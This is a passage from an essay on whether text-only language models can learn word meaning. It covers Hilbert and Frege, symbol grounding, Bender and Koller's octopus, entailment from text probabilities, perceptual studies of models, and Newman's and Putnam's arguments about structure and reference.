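In *Foundations of Geometry* (1899), the German mathematician David Hilbert set out axioms for points, lines and planes without first saying what these things are. His axioms imply, for example, that exactly one line passes through any two points. For Hilbert, the axioms define the terms, so a point is whatever stands in the right relations to lines and planes. He wrote to Frege that he could take any system of things as his points, even love, law and chimney sweeps, as long as the axioms held.

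Suppose three people form every possible committee of two. Any two of them then sit together on exactly one committee. If we call the people "points" and the committees "lines", then any two points lie on exactly one line. All of plane geometry is also true of numbers, if a point is a pair (*x*, *y*) and a line is the set of pairs that satisfy an equation such as *y* = 2*x* + 1. Hilbert used interpretations like this to prove that his axioms were consistent, since any contradiction in the geometry would reappear in arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* explains that Hilbert and Frege disagreed about such proofs as well as about the role of axioms.

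Frege replied that he couldn't tell from Hilbert's definitions whether his pocket watch was a point. He compared the axioms to equations with several unknowns, which may not have a unique solution. He thought they set a condition on a whole system of things, one that many systems can meet, rather than defining "point". According to the notes to the encyclopedia entry, Frege gave a better account than Hilbert of how the axioms work as definitions. Frege also thought that real axioms had to be truths about space, which we know through intuition. *The Frege–Hilbert controversy in context* (Rohr 2023) traces the dispute to their different ideas of intuition.

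Frege was right that the axioms don't fix what "point" refers to, but this isn't a defect for a mathematician. A theorem proved from the axioms holds for every system that satisfies them, so it doesn't matter which one Hilbert had in mind. "Point" therefore has a clear use in pure geometry without referring to anything in particular. But a surveyor measuring a field has to decide what counts as a point, such as the tip of a peg, and the axioms don't settle that. "Cat" is like the surveyor's "point", because people use it to talk about some things and not others. If it applied to anything with the right relations to other things, "the cat is asleep" wouldn't be about cats in particular. So Borchmann's comparison with axioms doesn't extend to most words.

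### Shared contexts and different inferences

Even if inferences determined meaning, it wouldn't follow that co-occurrence does. People feed cats and dogs, stroke them and take them to the vet, so the words "cat" and "dog" share most of their contexts and have similar embeddings. But the words support different inferences, since "Felix is a cat" implies that Felix is not a dog.

Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, while inference often isn't. "Felix is a cat" implies "Felix is an animal", but not the other way round. A language model's predictions can differ by direction, so they don't have this limitation. But they estimate what people are likely to write next, not what logically follows. Few people write "Felix is an animal" after "Felix is a cat", because readers can already infer it.

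If people avoid stating what they have already implied, then what they leave out of a text might itself be evidence about what the text implies.

### Whether a model can learn entailment from text

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that entailment can be determined from the probabilities of texts, given certain assumptions about the people who write them.

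Their simplest case assumes speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose John has no cats, one cat or two, with equal probability, and the only sentences are "John has no cats", "John has a cat" (meaning at least one) and "John has two cats". Someone who has just said "John has two cats" knows that he has two, so two sentences are true and the speaker is equally likely to say either. Repeating the sentence and adding "John has a cat" each have a probability of 1/2. But after "John has a cat", the probability of repeating it is 5/6 and that of adding "John has two cats" is only 1/6, because John may have just one. In general, *x* entails *y* exactly when

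p(xy) = p(xx)

where p(xy) is the probability of a text that starts with *x* followed by *y*.

People don't choose true sentences at random, so Merrill and colleagues also considered speakers who try to be informative and brief. They call them Gricean, after the philosopher Paul Grice. Such a speaker is more likely to say a sentence if it tells the listener something new, and less likely if it is long or complex. The condition for entailment then becomes

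p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. The left side compares adding *y* after *x* with stopping, and the right side compares repeating *y* with stopping. They are equal when *y* is as redundant after *x* as it is after itself. "I have two cats. I have a cat" is as pointless as "I have a cat. I have a cat."

The proof assumes an ideal model whose probabilities are all exact. Estimating these probabilities by counting would take about 10 billion sentences for entailments between four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about ten million times as many for ten-word sentences. The researchers tested their condition on an artificial language with seven utterances and three possible situations, using simulated Gricean speakers. Even a simple model that predicts each utterance from the previous two distinguished entailed from non-entailed pairs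 better than chance. But they doubted that the method would work with real language models, because people hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row, so training does little to improve a model's probability estimates for texts that repeat a sentence.

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried it on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. They used sets of sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailing or not, and turned the condition into a score:

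log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

According to the theory, the score should be near zero for entailment and higher otherwise. On the four general datasets, the score distinguished the pairs better than chance, but in the opposite direction, with entailed pairs tending to score higher. The predicted direction worked better for sentences with "and" and "or". On the general datasets, models that were better at predicting text were also better at detecting entailment.

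The reversal suggests that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. In books, news, reviews and other texts, Merrill and colleagues found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them. They roughly estimate that speakers who avoid redundancy would produce at most about 0.005%. Many of the redundant sentences repeated a point for emphasis, like a reviewer's complaint that a beer came with a lemon and not an orange. Others summed up or drew a conclusion. The researchers think such conclusions may explain the reversal, because an explanation makes the conclusion after it easier to process and so more likely. But they can't yet predict which constructions reverse, and errors in the models' probabilities could also be the cause. Rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other can also pass the test, which is a known gap in the proof.

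The experiment is good evidence that the probabilities contain information about entailment, and later models are much better at predicting text than Llama 2. But the researchers could tell which direction meant entailment only because people had labelled the pairs. Without the labels, someone could see that the scores differed but not what the difference meant.

These results support the recovery thesis, at least for relations between sentences, but not the sufficiency thesis. The proof defines entailment by the situations in which sentences are true, and it depends on speakers having beliefs about those situations and trying to convey them. It also shows only that relations between sentences can be recovered. From John's sentences, an ideal learner could work out that "John has two cats" says more than "John has a cat", but not what a cat is.

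### Inferentialist readings of language models

Arai and Tsugawa argue that Brandom's theory suits language models better than the theory that a word's meaning is its distribution. A model learns that apples are fruit, and learns the laws of logic, from the way people write, without anyone programming in these rules. This fits Brandom's view that formal logic comes from everyday inference. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and Arai and Tsugawa compare low ratings to the sanctions a community uses to enforce its norms. They conclude that for a chatbot, truth is a matter of agreement with the people who use and train it.

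A thought experiment meant to show that models have no fixed tie to the world replaces every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-coloured". The model would presumably then assert the new sentence, but a child brought up on the same false sentence would probably believe it too. The example shows that a model depends on what people tell it. It doesn't show that the model's word "apple" fails to be about apples, since the new sentence is false only if "apple" still refers to apples.

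Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that text-only models may fit hyper-inferentialism but not Brandom's strong inferentialism. They say their analysis still holds and could extend to models with other inputs, such as images. But this limits the support they can take from Brandom, because perception is part of his explanation of why inferences are enough for meaning. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, also favours an account based on inferential roles, but accepts that even inferentialism needs some interaction with the world.

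Other writers use Brandom's work against the models. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), models only produce candidate moves in the game of giving and asking for reasons, and humans decide what standing those moves have. This is a serious objection to the claim that a chatbot asserts things, if asserting means taking on a commitment, but a weaker objection to the claim that its words have meaning. A sentence in a phrasebook has meaning even though it doesn't commit anyone to anything.

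*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether conceptual role semantics applies to models, since their processing doesn't resemble what the theory describes. But the theory identifies a meaning by its role, and different mechanisms can play the same role, so we would have to compare the roles to settle the matter. Piantadosi and Hill similarly argue that we can't tell what a model means from its architecture or training data, only from how its internal states relate to each other.

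Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, challenge the theory using the word "and", where it seems strongest. They grant for the sake of argument that a model follows the rules for "and" perfectly. An AND gate, an electronic component whose output is on only when both inputs are on, also fits these rules, but it doesn't mean anything by its output. They argue that following the rules therefore amounts to meaning "and" only if the items on either side are already meaningful sentences. They think a model's sentences are not meaningful, because the model lacks the necessary intentions.

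A defender of conceptual role can accept the first half of this. Piantadosi and Hill themselves say that a symbol means "and" only if it interacts in the right way with symbols for "true" and "false", and a single gate has no such connections. A language model's "and" is connected to "not", "if", "cat" and thousands of other words. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a network of such connections, however large, can give any of its words a meaning if none of them had one to begin with.

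## The objection that text alone leaves words ungrounded

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that connections between words cannot by themselves give any word a meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary in which every definition is also in Chinese. You look up a word, find only unfamiliar characters, look those up and find more. Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round, because you pass from one meaningless symbol to another and never reach what any of them means.

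An adult who already speaks another language might, with great difficulty, learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. Scholars have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way, but Harnad points out that they relied on a first language, experience of the world, and guesses about the writers' likely subjects. A person with no first language would have none of these, and he thinks the task would be impossible for them. In a footnote, he adds that the whole of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. The footnote describes a text-only language model well, although Harnad wrote it about thirty years before such models became useful.

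Harnad argued against the idea, common in AI at the time, that thinking is manipulating symbols by rules that depend only on their shapes. He argued that people could interpret the output of such a program, but its meaning would be "parasitic" on the meanings in their heads, like the meaning of a book. He built on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, who imagined sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following English instructions for matching characters. The people outside get fluent answers, but Searle doesn't understand Chinese, so he concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

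A common reply to Searle is that the person in the room is only one part of a larger system. Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, suppose that the instructions simulate, in full detail, someone who speaks both Chinese and English. The whole system might then understand Chinese even if the person in the room doesn't. This may well defeat Searle's argument, but it doesn't help a text-only model much, because the symbols there get their grounding from the simulated speaker's experience, and a text-only model has no such experience.

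Harnad's own solution is to ground some words in the senses and use those words to ground others. Someone who sees many horses stores copies of the shapes they cast on her retina, which let her judge how alike two horses look. From feedback about which animals are horses, she also learns the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and "horse" becomes her name for animals with those features. If she learns "stripes" in the same way, a teacher can explain "zebra" in words alone, as a horse with stripes, and she could recognise a zebra the first time she saw one.

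Harnad thought a neural network could learn these features, and he listed networks as free of the grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) likewise notes that he aimed his argument only at symbolic AI. Text-only language models are not exempt just because they are neural networks. The networks Harnad had in mind receive images or sounds and learn to name them, while a text-only model receives only token numbers, which are as arbitrary as the characters in the dictionary. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) accepts that a problem analogous to Harnad's arises for models trained only on text.

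### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the paper that Piantadosi and Hill were answering. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the dispute began two years earlier with a blog post and a long Twitter argument.

In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island and knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how one speaker will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and sends the replies itself.

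The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining speaker describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would have no idea what to suggest, because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are. They add that its earlier replies seemed meaningful only because she supplied the meaning.

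The argument behind the story depends on a definition. Bender and Koller treat meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, where an intent is what a speaker wants to convey:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M, the set of pairs (e, i) in which a speaker could use the expression e to convey the intent i. These intents are about something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants something to happen to a window. Bender and Koller also recognise a conventional meaning that stays the same each time an expression is used, but they hold that it too connects language to things outside it. A text contains only the expressions, so a model trained to predict text is given only one half of each pair. They conclude that such a model can't learn meaning, however much text it is trained on.

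Critics object that the definition already contains the conclusion. If meaning is by definition a relation to something outside language, then text can't contain all of it, and the octopus thought experiment isn't needed to show this. Structuralists reject the definition, so the argument gives them no reason to change their minds. The definition isn't arbitrary, though, since people do use "bear" to talk about bears. The argument is a reasonable way to show that text leaves out reference, but it assumes its conclusion when used to show that a model's "bear" has no meaning of any kind.

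Another gap in the argument is that a learner who sees only one half of each pair can still learn something about the other half. Merrill and colleagues' proof about entailment, described in the previous section, is an example.

Bender and Koller discuss a similar case in which a model trains on a huge amount of code in the programming language Java, without ever seeing what the programs do, and is then asked for the output of a new program. They think this request is unfair. But real code often includes tests, which state what part of a program should return for a given input. They accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Ordinary text also contains many statements about how words connect to things, such as "a ripe tomato is red". The question is how much a learner can do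 with these statements if it has to interpret them using only other text.

Bender and Koller also used the bear attack to predict what models would be unable to do, and that prediction has failed. They gave the request to GPT-2, which produced useless answers, but current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Unlike the octopus, which had only two people's messages to learn from, these chatbots were trained on a vast number of texts about wild animals. Their sensible advice doesn't show that their words refer to bears, because Bender and Koller can say that the reader still supplies the meaning. But if useful answers to new questions don't count as evidence of meaning, then the octopus's failure to help with the bear shouldn't count as evidence that meaning is absent.

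### How many words a dictionary can't teach

Harnad and several colleagues later worked out how much a learner would have to know before a dictionary became useful. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, treated a dictionary as a network with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. The method is easiest to see in an invented dictionary of seven words:

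| Word | Words in its definition |
|---|---|
| hot | cold |
| cold | hot |
| fire | hot, light |
| light | fire |
| ice | cold, water |
| water | ice |
| ash | fire |

"Hot" and "cold" define each other here, as do "fire" and "light", and "ice" and "water". A learner who knows neither word in one of these circles can't learn either from the definitions. She therefore needs to know at least one word from each circle, such as "hot", "fire" and "ice", and can then look up the rest. Any choice of one word per circle works, so there are eight smallest sets, each with three words. In a real dictionary, too, a learner has to know at least one word in every circle of definitions. The researchers call the smallest set of words that includes one from every circle a minimal grounding set.

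Finding the smallest grounding set in a large dictionary takes a lot of computation. The researchers first removed every word that no definition uses, like "ash", and repeated this until no more words could be removed. They then searched the remaining words, which they call the kernel, for the smallest set.

| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
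| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

In each dictionary, fewer than 2% of the words are enough to define the rest. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for learners of English and are supposed to use only 2,000 basic words in their definitions. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found that both break this rule, but that far fewer than 2,000 words would be enough. The figures for the two larger dictionaries are close to the minimum but may not reach it, even after several days of computing. All four figures are also approximate because the researchers used only each word's most common meaning and ignored word order and grammatical words such as "if".

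The German word "Schadenfreude" shows how the researchers think learning would work. An English speaker can learn it from the definition "glee at another's misfortune", provided she knows those words. She probably learned "glee" from experience, when people applied it to someone who looked and acted gleeful and not to someone who didn't. The researchers make an exception for words that name a new sensation, because nobody can learn what "acetic" smells like from a definition.

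If words in a grounding set got their meaning from the senses, we would expect them to be unusually concrete, but the evidence for this is mixed. Each kernel has a core of words that depend only on one another, as "hot" and "cold" do in the small dictionary. People learn core words earlier and use them more often than other words, but core words are no more concrete than words outside the kernel. The more concrete words are in small groups around the core, like "fire" and "light", and the smallest grounding sets contain words from both the core and these groups. So the counts show how many words a person has to learn without definitions, but not that she learns them all through her senses. She might learn some by hearing other people use them in conversation, which is still learning from language.

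### Harnad's later view of language models

Harnad returned to the subject in *Language Writ Large* (2024), which is written as a conversation with GPT-4. He tells the program that it lacks grounding "just as a dictionary does", and that its words depend on the experience of the people who wrote its training text. He thinks it has no grounding at all. A definition can ground a new word only for someone who already has grounding for the words in the definition, so a system that starts with none can't get any from definitions.

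Harnad gives the example of a castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. She can learn which are safe by trial and error, at some risk. Someone who already knew could tell her which features to look for, as long as she had learned the words for them. GPT-4 could give her the same description. Harnad concludes that GPT-4 can ground words for other people without having any grounding itself, as a book can.

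Harnad concedes that only content words, such as "cat", need grounding. Grammatical words such as "if" have uses but no referents, and he thinks a learner can pick up those uses from the words' distribution. Conceptual role theorists say much the same about "and". The concession covers few words, however, since Harnad estimates that at least 95% of the words in a language are content words.

Harnad also concedes that ChatGPT surprised him. In 1990, he expected ungrounded programs to reveal their lack of grounding through absurd mistakes, such as failing to infer that a telephone is still there after you hang up and leave the room. Language models now rarely make mistakes like that. Harnad doesn't take this as evidence of grounding, and suggests that very large amounts of text may contain patterns that resemble the world. This is consistent with his test for grounding, which includes picking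 out the things that words refer to, something a text-only model can't do. But grounding makes less difference to what a program can do with words than he once thought.

He also warns that a minimal grounding set from a dictionary isn't a list of the words a child learns first, because lexicographers write for adults, and that children need far more contact with the world than the minimum suggests.

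### Whether the circle is vicious

Harnad's argument assumes that meaning passes from the defining words to the defined word. If so, some words need a meaning from another source. A structuralist denies that meaning passes from word to word. Words can depend on one another for their meaning as long as the relations between them carry enough information, which is also the answer given to Kumarila's charge of circularity in the section on Saussure.

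The relations in the seven-word dictionary give each word a place that no other word has. "Ash" is the only word that no definition uses, and "fire" is the only word that defines it. We can identify the rest by following the arrows from there. If we delete "ash", we can swap "hot" with "cold", "fire" with "ice" and "light" with "water" all at once, and every arrow still fits. Circularity itself isn't the problem, because both versions are equally circular and the one with "ash" still gives every word a unique position.

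However, suppose someone who knows no English works out the position of every word in the seven-word dictionary. She would know that "fire" is the only word that defines "ash". But she couldn't use "fire" to warn anyone, since she can't learn from the dictionary that the word has to do with flames. A much larger dictionary wouldn't help her unless she could work out from the extra structure what the words are about. So the circle is harmless to a structuralist who thinks that reference isn't part of meaning. A structuralist who thinks it is has to show that a rich enough structure also fixes what words refer to, which the next section discusses.

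Other philosophers accept that words need grounding but argue that text can provide it. *Understanding AI* (2024), a reply to Bender and Koller, argues that large bodies of text mirror the world, so that language models have an elementary kind of grounding. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that a model's output needs only the right patterns of co-occurrence with the right causes. People write "fire" near "smoke" partly because fires produce smoke, so the world is an indirect cause of the pattern. This is an attractive answer to Harnad, but it isn't structuralist, because the causes of a pattern aren't relations among signs, and two identical texts could have different causes. The proposal is therefore a version of the component thesis.

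Part of the disagreement is over what "grounding" means. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three kinds:

- perceptual grounding, through the senses and action
- causal grounding, through reliable channels of information from the world
- social grounding, through taking part in a community that gives and asks for reasons

Harnad's argument is about perceptual grounding, which a text-only model doesn't have. The suggestion about causes is about causal grounding. The paper concludes that models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because they use text written by people who have all three kinds of grounding. A later section discusses whether a model's words could refer through those people.

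### The structure of colour in text

If text does mirror the world, a model trained only on text should contain the structure of something people perceive. Colour is a good test, because researchers have measured in detail which colours look alike to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used 330 colour samples that 51 English speakers had named. They gave each of the 18 most common colour terms a position in CIELAB, a colour space whose three dimensions are lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow. The distance between two colours in this space corresponds to how different they look.

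They then obtained embeddings of the same 18 terms from three text-only models, including BERT. For each term, they averaged the model's vectors over 366 simple sentences saying that an object, such as a skirt, was that colour. They then checked whether terms with similar embeddings named similar colours.

The measure was Kendall's τ, the share of comparisons on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. BERT's best layer scored 0.24, which means that BERT and the colour space agree roughly 62% of the time on which of two pairs of colours is more alike, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the match was no longer statistically significant.

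So a text-only model contains some of the structure of colour, though fairly little. The match came mainly from broad groupings. For example, BERT put "violet" near "purple" and "pink" and far from "olive" and "black", as the colour space does, but it was less reliable about the order within a group. Simpler methods also captured some of this structure. Static embeddings from fastText scored 0.23, and a table of PMI values with three words of context on each side scored 0.17. Warm colours matched better than cool ones. Terms that often occur in fixed combinations tended to match worse, perhaps because "black" in "black market" has little to do with colour.

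Abdou and colleagues also trained a formula to convert embeddings into colours, using most of the 330 samples, and tested it on the rest. For BERT, the formula accounted for up to 76 percentage points more of the variation in colour than it did when they shuffled the colours. Despite the larger figure, this is weaker evidence about the embeddings than the 0.24 result, because the formula has hundreds of adjustable numbers for each dimension of colour. That is enough to assign each of 18 terms almost any colour, given the correct pairings. PMI vectors did nearly as well, at 70 to 72 points.

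The similarity result supports the recovery thesis, because it shows that relations between colour words in text partly follow relations between colours. It doesn't show that a model knows which colour is red, because the researchers matched the word "red" with the samples people call "red" before they compared anything. A learner with only the similarities would know that "violet" is close to "purple", but not which colour either word refers to. A later section covers whether a program could match two such systems of similarities without any examples.

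### Learning the rest from a few examples

If the structure is already there, a few examples might be enough to ground a whole group of words. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested this in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), using text-only models ranging from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. They showed each model several small worlds described in text, for example as grids of zeros with a single 1, along with the correct word for the position of the 1, such as "left". The model then had to name positions in new grids, including some whose names had not appeared in the examples, such as "right". They ran similar tests with compass directions, and with colours written as three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue.

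The smaller models did badly. GPT-3 learned many of the words it had examples for and got some of the others right. It might have remembered these pairings, since many web pages list colour names beside their codes. To check, Patel and Pavlick rotated the worlds, so that, for example, "north" pointed where "east" normally does. The words then had new referents but the same relations to one another. In another version, they assigned the words at random, which also destroyed the relations. GPT-3 did much better in the rotated worlds than in the random ones, so it was probably using the relations.

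This is what we would expect if the component thesis and the recovery thesis are both true. Text gives the model the relations between "north", "south", "east" and "west", and a few examples settle which direction is which. The result also fits Harnad's idea that a small number of grounded words could support many others. He could object that a grid of digits is still only symbols. That is true of the experiment, but if the same digits had come from a camera, the model's words would have been connected to something outside the text. Whether the words had that connection would depend on where the digits came from, even though the model's input would be the same in both cases.

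### Pitch, taste and the other senses

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of sounds, colours or tastes are. The models received written descriptions of the stimuli, such as web colour codes, and three examples of human ratings. The researchers averaged ten ratings for each pair and compared the result with human similarity ratings or with how often people confused the two stimuli. The best model in each case had a correlation with the human data of 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and for colour, 0.57 for spoken consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of musical instruments.

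Human raters don't agree perfectly either. Ratings from two halves of the human group correlated at 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, so GPT-4 did about as well as it could have on those two. The models' ratings also had some of the finer structure of human hearing. Like listeners in Western countries, the models rated two notes an octave apart as especially similar.

GPT-4 trained on images as well as text. The images might explain its improvement over the other two models on colour (by 0.15) but not its similar improvement on pitch (by 0.16), so Marjieh and colleagues attribute the improvement to better training on text.

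Some of this knowledge probably came from texts about perception. When the researchers prompted GPT-4 to explain its pitch ratings, its answers included octaves and frequency ratios, which it could have learned from books on music. This still supports the recovery thesis, but it differs from what Abdou and colleagues found, where the structure came from how people use colour words in general and not necessarily from explanations of colour.

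Marjieh and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 applies colour words to the same colours as people do. They gave it the codes of 330 colours and a list of 15 names, first in English and then in Russian. Russian has separate basic words for light blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*), and GPT-4 used both. It chose *goluboy* for 33 of the colours and *siniy* for 18, while Russian speakers chose them for 26 and 29. In English, its choices matched people's with a score of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with about 0.73 to 0.75 for two groups of people. Its most unusual choice was to call 46 of the colours turquoise, a name people chose for 15.

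GPT-4 connects "red" with one range of colour codes and "blue" with another, which it couldn't do from similarities alone. The code for pure red, FF0000, is an instruction for a screen to show full red light with no green or blue, and the light appears only when someone displays the colour. The model links words to codes, but it is people and the devices they build that link the codes to light.

Someone born blind is in a partly similar position with colour words. Marjieh and colleagues cite evidence that blind people can have a rich understanding of colour through language. It would be odd to say that "red" is meaningless when a blind person uses it, so a word doesn't need its own connection to the relevant sense. Harnad can accept this, because a blind person has learned many other words through touch, hearing and action, and these can ground the rest, whereas a text-only model has no such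 words.

The match with people gets worse when the questions are about bodily experience. Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models with people on about 4,442 English words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and about 3,500 participants. They covered three kinds of feature:

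- features not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing the thing is
- sensory features, meaning how strongly people experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body
- motor features, meaning how much people use their hands, feet, mouth and other parts of the body in dealing with it

Models from OpenAI and Google did the same rating tasks as people. Their ratings were most similar to human ratings on features that are neither sensory nor motor, less similar on sensory features, and least similar on motor features. Models also trained on images were closer to people on features related to vision.

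*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports a smaller gap for the senses. All the models except GPT-3.5 gave ratings close to human ones, but every model differed from people more than people differed from one another. GPT-4 did better than the newer GPT-4o, so later models aren't always closer to people.

Marjieh and colleagues' high correlations don't contradict Xu and colleagues' results, because the tasks were different. Pitch and colour have simple structures that people have described precisely in writing. Few people write down how much they use their feet or mouth to deal with a particular object, since their readers already know. This would explain why motor features are the hardest to recover, though Xu and colleagues' results don't establish it. A poor match might also mean that a model has the information but can't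 express it on a rating scale. If the first explanation is right, text is a good source for what people say about the world but not for what they take for granted, which limits the recovery thesis without refuting it. The benefit of images also fits the component thesis, because it suggests that perception can supply something about words that these models hadn't learned from text.

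## The objection that structure does not determine what words are about

Every count in the small invented table from the section on computing embeddings stays the same if we swap "cat" with "tea", "dog" with "coffee", "fed" with "hot" and "furry" with "drank".

| | fed | furry | drank | hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| tea | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| coffee | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

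If "cat" occurs near "fed" 4 times and "tea" occurs near "hot" 4 times, swapping "cat" with "tea" and "fed" with "hot" leaves those counts unchanged. Mathematicians call a swap that preserves all the relations in a structure an automorphism.

Suppose we replace all eight words with meaningless labels and give the table to a reader. She can work out that the rows form two pairs and that each pair goes with two of the columns. But she can't tell which pair are the animals, because everything the table records about one pair is also true of the other.

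Changing one count removes the symmetry. If "tea" occurs near "drank" 6 times instead of 4, every word has a position that no other word has. "Tea" is the only row with a 6, and "drank" is the column that contains it. "Coffee" is the row with a 3 in that column, and "hot" is the column where "coffee" has a 5. "Cat" is the row with two 4s, "dog" is the remaining row, and "fed" is the column where "dog" has a 5.

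Two readers working separately would now agree about which row is which. But neither could tell that the row with the 6 stands for a drink, because a unique position in the table doesn't connect a word to anything outside the table. For all they know, the table records how often four customers bought each of four products.

### Carnap's railway map

In *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), the German philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued that science describes things only by their structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* quotes his illustration, a map of the Eurasian railway network that shows the stations and the lines between them, but no names or distances. To find out which dot is which station, someone can compare the map with the real network:

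1. She looks for the junctions where the most lines meet. Suppose there are twenty of them, with eight lines each.
2. For each junction, she counts the stations along each line before the next junction. Two junctions will hardly ever have the same eight numbers.
3. If some do, she compares their neighbours, for example by checking how many lines meet there and whether the neighbours have direct connections to one another.

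Carnap accepted that two stations might still match, in which case he would bring in relations other than the railway. If two places matched in every relation known to science, he thought science could not tell them apart. A traveller might object that he is in one place and not the other, but a man just like him in the other place would say the same thing.

Carnap's railway map suggests that a position in a network can identify something as a name does, but the connections identify the stations only after someone has settled what kind of connection the lines represent. Carnap's reader can compare the map with the real railway, and she knows that the lines stand for tracks. Without that knowledge, she might take the map for a diagram of water pipes or friendships.

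### Newman's proof

The mathematician Max Newman turned this point into a general objection in the same year, although his target was Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that we would then know almost nothing about that world.

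Two systems have the same structure if we can match their members one to one so that members of the first are related exactly when their partners in the second are. Such a matching is called an isomorphism. In Newman's example, we draw a dot for each person in a group and join two dots with a line if those people know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, although being joined by a line is nothing like knowing someone.

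His proof is short:

1. Take any set B of *n* things with a relation S between some of them.
2. Take any other set A of *n* things, and pair each member of A with a member of B in any way you like.
3. Define a relation R on A, which holds between two members exactly when S holds between their partners.
4. A with the relation R now has the same structure as B with the relation S.

We can do this with the table by matching its four nouns with four planets and its four context words with four kitchen utensils. If "cat" goes with Mars and "fed" with a fork, we assign the number 4 to Mars and the fork, and so on for the rest of the table. The planets and utensils then have exactly the same structure as the words. So if we know only that some relation gives a set of things a certain structure, we know only how many things are in the set.

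Rejecting R as not a real relation, because it is just a list of pairs, does not answer the objection. Newman gave an example with four events. Suppose the structure we want relates the first event to each of the other three, and no other pairs. If we name the first event *a* and the others *α*, *β* and *γ*, then the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces this structure. This relation is trivial, but it is more than a list. A defender of Russell would therefore have to say that only important relations count. Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic feature of events nobody perceives. He concluded that we must know directly what at least one relation is, such as what it is for two events to be close together in space and time.

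The structure of a text is informative even if the objection holds. Newman said that statements about structure are informative when they concern a definite relation, and "occurs within a few words of" is a definite relation. Discovering the structure of English words under this relation takes work. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, makes a similar distinction between two readings of Russell. On one reading, we know only how many objects the world contains. On the other, we know how the relations between objects are structured, which is far from trivial, but we don't know which objects they are.

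Newman's proof causes trouble at the step from the text to the world. If a structuralist says that "cat" refers to cats because things in the world have the same structure as English words, she has to say which relation between the things she means. If any relation is allowed, planets and utensils fit the structure as well as animals and drinks do. The study that compared BERT's colour words with human colour vision avoided this problem because the researchers specified in advance that the relation was how similar two colours look. But they took that relation from experiments on human vision, not from the structure of the text.

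### Putnam's permutation argument

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that the problem remains even if we know which sentences are true. Suppose Felix is a cat, and we reinterpret English so that "Felix" refers to the Eiffel Tower, "the Eiffel Tower" refers to Felix, and every other name refers to what it did before. We also adjust every predicate so that the same sentences stay true. "Is a cat" applies to the Eiffel Tower and to every cat except Felix. "Is made of iron" applies to Felix and to every iron thing except the Eiffel Tower.

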